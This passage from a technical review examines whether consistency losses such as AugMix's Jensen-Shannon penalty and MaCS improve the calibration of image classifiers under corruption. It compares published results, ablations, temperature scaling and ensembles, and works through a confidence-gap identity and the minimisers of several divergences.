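$$\frac{p_i}{3}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)\right).$$

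For the first class this is 0.030, or 0.36 after multiplying by 12. If the first class is correct, the label term pushes the clean logit up by 0.10 while the penalty pushes it down by 0.36. Confidence on the clean image therefore falls until the three predictions are closer together. With a penalty weight of 12, a network can become very confident about a clean image only if it makes nearly the same prediction for the altered copies. That could reduce overconfidence, although the calculation ignores the network weights that the three predictions share.

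Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, varied the weight on the consistency loss in a version of AugMix that chooses the blending proportions to make the training images as hard as possible. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 88.9% with a weight of 1, 90.7% with 10 and 90.3% with 15. They did not measure calibration, which might be better with a different weight.

### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

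AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for a good augmentation policy. Hendrycks and colleagues removed five of these operations: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. Contrast and brightness changes are among the 15 test corruptions, and the other three operations might overlap with the test corruptions. The remaining operations include no noise or blur.

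This follows the benchmark's rule against training on its own corruptions. For a fair comparison, the authors also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment. Later users of AugMix have not always followed this rule. MosaicML's *aug mix*, the documentation for its library version, recommends the full set of operations and warns that this rules out evaluation on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

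### Calibration on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR experiments used four kinds of network and the same AugMix settings throughout. The table gives the RMS calibration error in percent. "Standard" training uses only random flips and crops.

| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, AugMix | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 5.4 | 2.2 | 21.2 | 5.2 |
| DenseNet | 7.5 | 5.0 | 26.7 | 11.7 |
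| Wide ResNet | 6.8 | 4.2 | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| ResNeXt | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
| Mean | 5.7 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 8.5 |

On corrupted images, AugMix reduced the calibration error of every network by roughly half or more. The reduction on clean images was smaller and less consistent, with no change for ResNeXt.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared AugMix with five other training methods. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Adversarial training adds small perturbations to the training images, chosen to make the network fail. The next table shows averages over the four networks and adds the classification error, also in percent.

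| Method | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Classification error, clean | Classification error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 23.0 | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 | 4.9 | 30.2 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 23.5 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 4.6 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 26.0 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
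| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 12.5 |

Mixup and adversarial training come closest to AugMix in calibration on corrupted images, but both are poorly calibrated on clean ones. Mixup even has a lower calibration error on corrupted images than on clean ones, probably because its blended labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, train the network to be less confident. This would make the network underconfident on clean images, where its accuracy is 95%, but better calibrated on corrupted images, where its accuracy drops to 76%. The table cannot confirm this because RMS calibration error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Adversarial training also produces more than three times as many mistakes on clean images as standard training.

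AugMix seems to work differently from Mixup. Under standard training, corruption raises the classification error by 23.6 points and the calibration error by 17.3 points, or about 0.7 points of calibration error for each point of lost accuracy. Under AugMix, the increases are 7.4 and 4.9 points, again a ratio of about 0.7. This comparison is rough because the RMS calibration error is not an average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it suggests that models trained with AugMix stay better calibrated largely because they stay more accurate.

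The comparison does not include a temperature-scaled network. Temperature scaling takes little compute and often reduces calibration error even under corruption, so the table shows that AugMix beats other training methods but not how much of its advantage would remain after temperature scaling.

### ImageNet-C and increasing severity

On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, for 180 epochs with AugMix. The network's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 68.4%, compared with 80.6% for standard training, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for all 15 corruption types, including by 14 or 15 points for the three kinds of noise, although AugMix adds no noise in training.

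A separate test on CIFAR-10 helps explain this. The researchers added wave patterns of different frequencies to the test images, one at a time. The standard network's error rate exceeded 80% for some of the finest patterns. The AugMix network was far more robust to medium and fine patterns, and noise consists largely of such fine detail.

AugMix also made predictions more stable on ImageNet-P, where images change gradually from frame to frame. The mean flip rate, which measures how often the predicted class changes between frames as a percentage of AlexNet's rate, fell from 57.2% to 37.4%. This is less surprising than an improvement in calibration, because training with the JSD loss directly encourages stability.

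Hendrycks and colleagues graph the RMS calibration error on ImageNet-C at each severity, with clean images at severity zero. The curves for AugMix and for an ensemble of networks stay nearly flat as classification error rises. They conclude from this that calibration is "roughly preserved". If so, the network's confidence must fall about as fast as its accuracy.

The flat curve could also come from a network that is underconfident on clean images and overconfident by the same amount on badly corrupted ones, because RMS calibration error treats both alike. AugMix also had better Brier scores, but these partly reflect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error more than doubled from clean to corrupted images, and later measurements show its calibration worsening as corruption becomes more severe.

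### What the ablation shows about the JSD

Hendrycks and colleagues ran an ablation of AugMix, removing parts of the method to see how much each one contributes. They used a Wide ResNet and measured classification error in percent. The "random chains" variant applies one random chain of operations to each image, without blending.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
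| Random chains | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains and JSD | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains and JSD (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The JSD lowers the error in all four comparisons. The reduction on CIFAR-10-C is 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 points with mixing, and on CIFAR-100-C it is 2.8 and 3.9 points. But most of AugMix's improvement comes from the altered images. Mixed chains without the JSD account for 13.8 points of its 15.7-point reduction on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 points of its 17.4-point reduction on CIFAR-100-C.

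Even these modest gains may not come from the JSD penalty alone, because adding it also changes which images the network learns to label and triples the number of images it processes per step. Without the penalty, altered images can affect training only through the label term. When the penalty is added, AugMix applies the label term to the clean image and uses two altered copies in the penalty. A stricter control would process the same three images and apply the label term to all of them.

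The ablation also omits calibration results, so the 2019 experiments don't show how much of the fall in calibration error from 23.0 to 8.5 on CIFAR-10-C came from the consistency loss rather than the rest of AugMix. Later ablations do measure calibration.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) also provide an indirect clue through a comparison in *PIXMIX*, which introduces a method that mixes training photographs with fractals and other complex pictures. They trained AugMix without the JSD penalty because it needs at least three times the memory per batch. The RMS calibration errors, in percent, were as follows.

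| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Mixup | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| AugMix without JSD | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| PixMix | 3.7 | 8.1 |

The standard CIFAR-10 value is close to the 23.0 that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for corrupted images in 2019, so these figures probably describe corrupted images too. If they do, the augmentation alone reduced calibration error by about 59%, compared with 63% for the full method in 2019. The networks and training differed, so the gap between the two percentages does not measure the effect of the JSD loss. Still, a large calibration gain does not require a consistency loss. PixMix did even better without one, by training the network to give each mixed picture the original label.

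### AugMix in later comparisons

The 2019 accuracy results have held up well when other groups repeated them. Wang and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet and ResNeXt with AugMix and found errors of 11.0% and 10.9% on CIFAR-10-C, against 11.2% and 10.9% originally. On ImageNet, AugMix helped the smaller ResNet-18 less. Mean corruption error fell from 87.5% to 83.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 69.8% to 68.1%, whereas it had risen with the ResNet-50.

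*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found a smaller drop in accuracy on clean images with AugMix. It lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by 0.15 points, while PixMix lowered it by 2.62 points and DeepAugment, which distorts images with a second neural network, lowered it by 4.43.

Newer methods are more accurate on corrupted images. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them, including its own pipeline of computer-generated images and artistic style transfer. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

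| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 48.1 | 24.7 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 65.0 | 39.6 |
| NoisyMix | 92.4 | 72.4 | 40.9 |
| Siedel and colleagues' pipeline | 91.4 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

TrivialAugment picks operations at random from AutoAugment's set, so its small lead over AugMix may partly come from training on contrast and brightness changes. NoisyMix builds on AugMix, keeping the mixed chains and the JSD penalty and adding noise and blending inside the network. Its strong result shows that a very accurate method can include the penalty, but the penalty doesn't help everywhere. When Siedel and colleagues added it to their own pipeline, accuracy rose by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.76 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.94 on Tiny ImageNet-C, even though the network processed three times as many images. The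 penalty may add little once the augmentation is varied enough.

Readers of such comparisons also need to check whether "AugMix" includes the JSD loss. MosaicML omits it from its version because of the extra computation, and the PixMix experiments omitted it because of memory. A poor result for the augmentation alone would be weak evidence about the effect of consistency training.

Few of these comparisons report calibration, and one that does is unfavourable to AugMix. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a Bayesian one, whose weights are probability distributions, and trained it for ten more epochs with each method.

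| Method | ECE, clean | Mean ECE, ImageNet-C | Mean error, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.043 | 0.062 | 61.7% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.059 | 63.3% |
| AugMix | 0.084 | 0.156 | 61.5% |

AugMix had the lowest classification error of the three but by far the worst calibration. This reverses the 2019 ranking, in which CutMix had more than twice AugMix's calibration error on corrupted images. When Matymov and colleagues let the network learn the AugMix settings during training, mean ECE on ImageNet-C fell only to 0.149.

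The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which ranking is more typical. Matymov and colleagues give a JSD weight of 12 in the details of their AugMix experiments, but do not state whether the AugMix network in this comparison used the JSD penalty. They also started from a trained network, whose predictions were already far from uniform. If the penalty works partly by keeping a network from becoming confidently wrong about altered images, ten more epochs of training may be too late for it to help. Mixup and CutMix avoid this problem because their blended labels directly penalise excessive confidence at any stage of training.

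## Image studies that separate the consistency loss from the augmentation

Three training runs would show what a consistency loss adds to a set of altered images.

| Run | Label loss on | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | clean images | no |
| B | clean images and altered copies | no |
| C | clean images and altered copies | yes |

Comparing runs A and B shows the effect of the altered images, and comparing B and C shows the effect of the penalty. All three runs should process the same number of images and be tested for calibration on both clean and corrupted images. AugMix differs slightly from run C because its label loss covers only the clean image. Comparing AugMix with run B therefore tests whether a network learns more from an altered image by matching its own prediction on the clean image or by fitting the label.

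Jeong and Shin come close to this design. Their baseline trains on images with Gaussian noise, and their method adds a consistency loss to that same training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. They measured the smoothed classifier's guaranteed radius, but not its calibration. The paper calls the loss "calibrated" in a sense from learning theory, meaning that a network that minimises the loss also minimises the chance that noise changes its answer, though it can still be confidently wrong.

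### Strong augmentation without the penalty

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) kept AugMix's images but replaced its consistency penalty with a way of combining two training images. The method measures how sensitive the loss is to each region of each image, which indicates where the main object is. It then chooses a mask that sets which image appears in each region, and moves important regions that the mask would hide to places where they stay visible. The label blends the two original labels, as in Mixup. The table gives classification errors in percent for a Wide ResNet.

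| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.14 | 49.08 |
| AugMix with JSD | 20.45 | 32.22 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 42.46 |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images, no JSD | 16.50 | 29.91 |

The method in the last row beats AugMix on clean and corrupted images, and it needs one extra pass through the network per step instead of two. AugMix's images account for much of the result, since Puzzle Mix on ordinary images has a corruption error above 42%.

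In the 2019 ablation, adding the JSD penalty lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 39.8% to 35.9% with the same kind of images. Puzzle Mix drops the penalty but also changes the images and the labels, so it shows only that another technique can replace the penalty. These errors also don't measure confidence, which blended labels tend to lower.

PixMix is the better example of a method that improves calibration strongly without the consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it had a lower calibration error on ImageNet than every other augmentation method they tested, including AugMix. Compared with standard training, it halved the calibration error on ImageNet-C and cut it by 14.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C̄, a second set of corruptions. The error also grew much more slowly as the corruptions became more severe. A nearly flat calibration curve like AugMix's is therefore not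 in itself evidence that the consistency loss improves calibration.

### Agreement under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is the easiest alteration to analyse. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2023) introduces DiGN, which uses fully labelled data and applies a consistency loss under this noise. Calibration is a stated aim in its title and in that of a 2021 workshop poster at the ICML machine-learning conference, *Consistency Regularization for Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers*. Khazem describes the theory behind DiGN as control over gradient norms, which limits how steeply the network's output changes with the image.

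A short calculation shows why agreement under noise has this effect. If the noise is small and has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, expanding the KL divergence to second order and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\bigl\|\nabla_x \ln p_k(x)\bigr\|^2.$$

The penalty grows with the squared slope of the log-probabilities, so reducing the penalty flattens the network's output around each training image. The penalty also grows with the square of the noise level $\sigma$. If a method draws $\sigma$ from a range of values, the strongest noise contributes most of the penalty.

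For two classes, let $s(x)$ be the difference between the two logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The right-hand side then simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\;p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2.$$

A network can reduce this penalty by making $s$ flatter, which is the intended effect, or by shrinking the factor $p(1-p)$. Suppose training multiplies all the logits by one constant, as temperature scaling does. From a starting confidence of 0.9, lowering confidence to 0.7 cuts the penalty to 35% of its original value, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the penalty to 48%. Under this scaling the penalty peaks at a confidence of about 0.92 and falls in both directions, so agreement under small noise does not by itself favour lower confidence. The label loss and the data determine whether confidence rises or falls, so the effect has to be measured.

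### MaCS: noise, blur and a margin

Khazem provides such measurements for Margin and Consistency Supervision (MaCS). This method alters images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a mild Gaussian blur. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + 0.1\,\max(0,\,1-\gamma)^2 + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \tilde{x})\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered copy, and the margin $\gamma$ is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. The second term penalises clean images whose margin is below 1. With two classes, a margin of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the correct class. At a probability of 0.6, the margin is 0.41 and the term adds 0.035 to the loss, compared with an NLL of 0.51. At 0.9, the term adds nothing. The margin term therefore acts on images that the network gets wrong or barely right, and it stops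 rewarding confidence well before the NLL does.

An ablation with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, measures each term's contribution on clean CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy and ECE are in percent. The last column is their sum, which equals the average confidence if the network is overconfident in every bin.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.53 | 19.29 | 2.112 | 94.8 |
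| Margin only | 75.89 | 16.45 | 1.856 | 92.3 |
| Consistency only | 76.21 | 14.32 | 1.623 | 90.5 |
| Both | 77.65 | 12.62 | 1.399 | 90.3 |

The consistency loss improves calibration more than the margin term does. It lowers ECE by 5.0 points when used alone and by 3.8 points when added to the margin term.

If the networks are overconfident throughout, the last column also suggests how the consistency loss reduces ECE. The loss raises accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers average confidence by 4.3, so about 86% of the reduction comes from lower confidence. This matches the earlier gradient calculation for a one-way KL with no stop-gradient. AugMix's advantage on corrupted images, by contrast, seemed to come largely from higher accuracy.

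The ablation separates the consistency loss from the margin term but not from the augmentation. Unlike the standard network, the "consistency only" network is trained with noisy and blurred images. The ablation lacks run B, which would train on the same altered images with their labels and no penalty. Some of the 5.0 points might come from the altered images alone. In the PixMix experiments, AugMix kept much of its gain without its JSD loss.

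The effect is far larger with a ResNet-50, whose ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images falls from 24.57% to 3.13%. This is an 87% reduction, compared with 35% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The kind of alteration matters little here. MaCS reaches an ECE of 4.21% with noise alone and 3.89% with blur alone. Accuracy is still about 68% when JPEG compression or small rotations and shifts replace both, compared with 69.2% for noise and blur together and 63.4% for standard training. The method plausibly works mainly by counteracting overfitting, which almost any mild alteration can help with.

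### How far the MaCS results carry

Khazem's baseline was weak. The standard ResNet-50 reached 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 despite starting from ImageNet weights, while Kim and colleagues' standard Wide ResNet reached 78.9%. The difference is larger on corrupted images. Khazem's AugMix network classified 44.1% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly, whereas the four AugMix networks of 2019 averaged 87.5% and Siedel and colleagues' AugMix network reached 86.6%. A gap of more than 40 points with the same method suggests that something in Khazem's training or testing set-up lowered accuracy. The calibration gains might be much smaller on a well-trained network.

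All the MaCS calibration figures above are for clean images. For corrupted images, the main tables report only accuracy. A second problem is that the alterations used in training overlap with the test corruptions. Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 standard corruption types, and the benchmark's rules exclude them from training. Khazem acknowledges the overlap and breaks the results down by corruption type. The figures are accuracies in percent for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C.

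| Corruption type | Standard | MaCS | AugMix | MaCS and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 31.2 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| Blur | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| Weather | 47.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Digital | 52.1 | 53.4 | 54.2 | 55.6 |

MaCS gains 2.7 and 2.3 points on the corruption types that overlap with its training, and 0.8 and 1.3 on the others, so less than half of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar corruptions. AugMix does better than MaCS on all four types, including noise and blur, which AugMix never uses in training. Combining the two methods gives the best accuracy, so a second consistency loss may help a network that already has AugMix's. But the combination also adds noise and blur to the training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency loss either.

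The paper also contains inconsistencies that call for caution about the smaller differences it reports. It gives the same pair of average margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for ResNet-50 in one place and for ConvNeXt-Tiny in another. Its sensitivity estimate for the standard network is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. On a 32 × 32 colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. A sensitivity of 4.87 per unit of length would mean that some logit changes by about 27, although the average largest logit is 8.7.

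DiGN would have been an informative comparison because it uses a consistency loss without the margin term. Khazem leaves this comparison to future work, saying that DiGN focuses on vision transformers with patch-based augmentation. That description fits a different method, by Qin and colleagues (2022), which Khazem's discussion cites under DiGN's name. Khazem trained two vision transformers but reports detailed calibration results only for convolutional networks.

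### AugMix with ensembles and Mixup

If consistency training lowers confidence, combining it with other methods that do the same, such as ensembling, could lower it too far. For example, if one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.3, 0.7), their average prediction is (0.6, 0.4). Its confidence is 0.6, although the two networks had an average confidence of 0.8. Averaging predictions can never raise confidence above the networks' average confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. This corrects overconfidence, but it makes an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident.

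Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that using Mixup with ensembles can worsen calibration. Mixup's blended labels already make each network underconfident, and averaging the predictions makes them more so. They tested Wide ResNets on clean and corrupted images with three kinds of ensemble. MC-dropout averages 20 predictions from one network, each made with different units switched off. A deep ensemble averages four separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble also has four members, but they share most of their weights to save memory. The table gives ECE in percent for deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble, which they also combined with AugMix.

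| Ensemble and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| with Mixup | 6.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| with AugMix | 1.02 | 2.6 | 2.96 | 7.1 |
| with AugMix and Mixup | 1.71 | 2.8 | 4.19 | 4.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.78 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| with Mixup | 6.15 | 8.0 | 9.42 | 8.9 |
| with AugMix | 0.59 | 3.3 | 5.13 | 6.7 |
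| with AugMix and Mixup | 2.71 | 4.3 | 6.86 | 7.6 |

AugMix greatly improves calibration on corrupted images for both of these ensembles. Both reach about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a weak baseline does not explain the improvement. Wen and colleagues do not test AugMix without the JSD loss, so their results confirm only the benefit of the full method.

Results on clean images are less uniform. Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix combines safely with ensembles because it leaves the labels alone, and their plots of confidence against accuracy show no underconfidence. Their claim holds on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 AugMix raises the deep ensemble's clean ECE from 2.1% to 5.13%. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. One possible explanation is that the JSD loss itself lowers confidence, as its gradient suggests, and averaging four such networks then makes the ensemble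 underconfident even without blended labels.

Adding Mixup to AugMix makes clean calibration worse in all four cases. Under corruption, it improves calibration only for BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100-C, where ECE falls from 7.1% to 4.8%. Mixup slightly raises the ensembles' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, from 89.5% to about 90%, whereas in the 2019 result it increased AugMix's error on the same benchmark.

Wen and colleagues propose a correction called CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for every class on a held-out set, and applies Mixup only to classes where the network is overconfident. It applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. CAMixup combined with AugMix and BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 0.45% on CIFAR-10 and 2.35% on CIFAR-100. It also had the lowest ECE of the BatchEnsemble variants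 on corrupted images, at 2.4% and 4.4% respectively. It works less well with deep ensembles, where AugMix alone has a lower ECE on three of the four test sets.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, and it takes almost no computation. Khazem applied it to ResNet-50s trained in six different ways and measured calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images before and after. Label smoothing gives the correct class a training target slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

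| Training | ECE before | NLL before | ECE after | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaCS | 3.13 | 1.310 | 2.68 | 1.248 |
| AugMix | 5.83 | 1.382 | 2.76 | 1.275 |
| Label smoothing | 3.14 | 1.576 | 2.89 | 1.356 |
| Mixup | 7.52 | 1.407 | 2.95 | 1.298 |
| Focal loss | 12.86 | 1.550 | 3.18 | 1.342 |
| Standard | 24.57 | 2.458 | 3.42 | 1.385 |

Before temperature scaling, MaCS has an ECE 21.4 points lower than standard training. After scaling, the difference is 0.74 points, so fitting a single number, the temperature, removes about 97% of the advantage. A standard network with scaling (3.42%) is nearly as well calibrated as MaCS without it (3.13%). That difference of 0.3 points could be chance, since the unscaled MaCS result had a standard deviation of 0.49 points over three training runs. The gap between AugMix and MaCS after scaling is even smaller, at 0.08 points.

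Khazem concludes that the two added losses improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling can achieve alone. The NLL figures give this some support, because after scaling, MaCS still has an NLL 0.137 lower than standard training. But NLL also depends on accuracy, and MaCS is about six percentage points more accurate, so some or all of the difference may come from accuracy rather than calibration.

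Temperature scaling is best suited to clean test images. When Wen and colleagues added it to ensembles trained with CAMixup, it improved ECE on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

A rough comparison across papers favours AugMix over temperature scaling under corruption. The quartiles that Ovadia and colleagues report for temperature-scaled networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images imply an average ECE of at least 0.06. Wen and colleagues' AugMix ensembles average 0.026 and 0.033 on similar corruptions. Ensembling alone does not explain the lower ECE, because their ensembles without AugMix average 0.129 and 0.098. However, the networks and corruption sets differ between the papers. A direct test would fit a temperature to an AugMix network and to a standard one, then compare both on the same corrupted images.

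### Training cost

MaCS runs the network on two versions of each training image and AugMix on three. Khazem timed both methods on six networks. On average, a MaCS training step took 1.96 times as long as a standard one (range 1.74 to 2.11), and an AugMix step took 2.97 times as long (range 2.39 to 3.46). Neither method slows the finished network down, whereas a deep ensemble of four networks needs four times the computation for both training and prediction.

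Methods that add less training time can come close to MaCS on some measures. Label smoothing adds about 2% to the training time and has almost the same ECE as MaCS on clean CIFAR-100 images (3.14% against 3.13%), but its accuracy is nearly four points lower. On CIFAR-10, its ECE is 5.44%, compared with 2.48% for MaCS.

A method that takes twice as long per step should also beat a standard network given the same total computation. Kim and colleagues checked this for Puzzle Mix, which needs an extra pass to find the important regions of each image. When they halved the number of training epochs and doubled the initial learning rate, the error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 15.95% to 16.23%, still well below the 20.44% of AugMix in the same comparison. The equivalent control for consistency losses would give the extra computation to run B, which has no penalty, so that it processes as many altered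 images as the run with the penalty.

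## When agreement improves calibration and when it preserves overconfidence

In the image experiments, AugMix seemed to improve calibration largely by keeping accuracy high on corrupted images, while Khazem's consistency loss improved it mostly by lowering confidence. An identity describes both effects and shows when a consistency loss leaves a model overconfident.

### The confidence-gap identity

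Let $C$ and $A$ be a network's average confidence and accuracy on clean inputs, and $C'$ and $A'$ the same averages on corrupted copies. The confidence gap is confidence minus accuracy. Adding and subtracting $C$ and $A$ gives

$$C' - A' = (C - A) + (C' - C) + (A - A').$$

The gap on corrupted inputs, average confidence minus accuracy, equals the gap on clean inputs plus the change in confidence and the fall in accuracy. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal if the network is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

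Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 96% confidence on clean images, and its accuracy falls to 80% on corrupted ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images is the clean gap plus the change in confidence plus the drop in accuracy. If confidence stays at 96%, the gap is 1 + 0 + 15 = 16 points. If confidence falls to 85%, the gap is 1 − 11 + 15 = 5 points.

A consistency loss pulls $C'$ towards $C$. If the two become equal, the corrupted gap is $C - A'$, which can shrink only if accuracy on corrupted images rises or confidence on clean images falls. Both the clean and corrupted gaps can be small only if accuracy on corrupted images rises, because when confidence is the same on both kinds of image, the sizes of the two gaps add up to at least the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. If accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, for example, lowering confidence to 87.5%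 leaves the network underconfident by 7.5 points on clean images and overconfident by 7.5 points on corrupted ones.

Equal average confidence on clean and corrupted images is a much weaker condition than agreement on each image. If a network gave the same probabilities for every image and its corrupted copy, it would also give the same answers, so its accuracy could not fall. In the 16-point case, the network must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 15% of the images while staying confident overall. With two classes, a switch from (0.96, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.96) has a KL divergence of 2.92, so switches like this on 15% of the images would add 0.44 to the average. A network with a low consistency loss on these corruptions could not behave this way. Overconfidence is a danger on corruptions unlike the alterations used in training, where the network may have learned to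 stay confident but not to answer correctly.

### The ideal prediction for a corrupted input

Accuracy sometimes has to fall, because heavy blur or noise destroys information. The best prediction then follows from probability theory. Write $y$ for the label, $x$ for the clean image and $x'$ for the corrupted one, and assume that the corruption adds no information about the label, so that anyone who has seen $x$ learns nothing more from $x'$. Then

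$$P(y \mid x') = \sum_x P(x \mid x')\,P(y \mid x).$$

The right prediction for a corrupted image is the average of the right predictions for all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each clean image is to be the source. If a blurred image is equally likely to have come from two clean images, and the right probabilities of "cat" for those images are 0.95 and 0.35, then the right probability for the blurred image is 0.65.

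This average keeps the network calibrated. On the two clean photographs, the best answers are "cat", with 95% confidence, and "not a cat", with 65% confidence. Mean confidence and expected accuracy are both 80%. On the blurred image, the best answer is "cat", and confidence and expected accuracy are both 65%. Both fall by 15 points, so the last two terms of the identity cancel.

A KL penalty with a fixed clean target has this average as its minimiser. Let $p_x$ be the clean predictions, $w_x$ the weights of the sources, $\bar p$ the weighted average of the clean predictions and $q$ the corrupted prediction. The average penalty splits into two parts:

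$$\sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q) = \sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the second part depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. In the example, the first part is 0.224 nats, so the penalty stays positive even at the ideal prediction. A penalty below 0.224 nats would mean that the network had either changed its clean predictions or learned to distinguish the two sources.

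Other divergences have different minimisers. The table gives the corrupted prediction that minimises each penalty, with the clean predictions fixed at 0.95 and 0.35.

| Penalty | Best corrupted prediction | Excess over 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖corrupted) | 0.650 | 0 |
| Two-way JSD | 0.689 | 0.039 |
| Symmetrised KL | 0.708 | 0.058 |
| KL(corrupted‖clean) | 0.762 | 0.112 |

In this example, every penalty except the first leaves the network overconfident about the blurred image. The reversed KL does worst because its minimiser averages the logits, which gives the very confident source more influence.

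The ideal target also requires calibrated clean predictions. Suppose the true cat probabilities of the two sources are 0.95 and 0.75, but the network gives 0.99 and 0.91. The target for the blurred image is then 0.95 instead of 0.85. Even if the optimisation works perfectly, agreement preserves the overconfidence, leaving the corrupted prediction 10 points too high, which is the average gap for the clean predictions.

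*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a more general condition for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Calibration carries over to the new inputs if and only if the average true label probability at each level of predicted probability stays the same. A classifier that meets this condition can still be poorly calibrated both before and after the shift. In the paper's example, the inputs are numbers, centred on −0.5 before the shift and on 0.5 after it. The classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.75 at both −1 and 1, where that class's true probability is 0.5, so at this level it is overconfident by 25 percentage points before and after the shift.

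Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss for use when unlabelled examples of the new inputs are available. The loss compares average label probabilities between the old and new inputs at each confidence level. A second output layer must estimate these probabilities, so the result depends on how well that layer performs on the new inputs. Unlike the loss in AugMix, this loss doesn't compare an image with its own corrupted copy, so the network can become less confident as an image gets worse.

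### Why training can miss the average

During training, the network can often identify which clean image a corrupted one came from, contrary to the assumption behind the averaging argument. Two photographs almost never produce exactly the same altered copy, and an AugMix copy contains on average half of the original image. A large network can therefore learn to recognise the source of each copy and repeat its prediction for that source.

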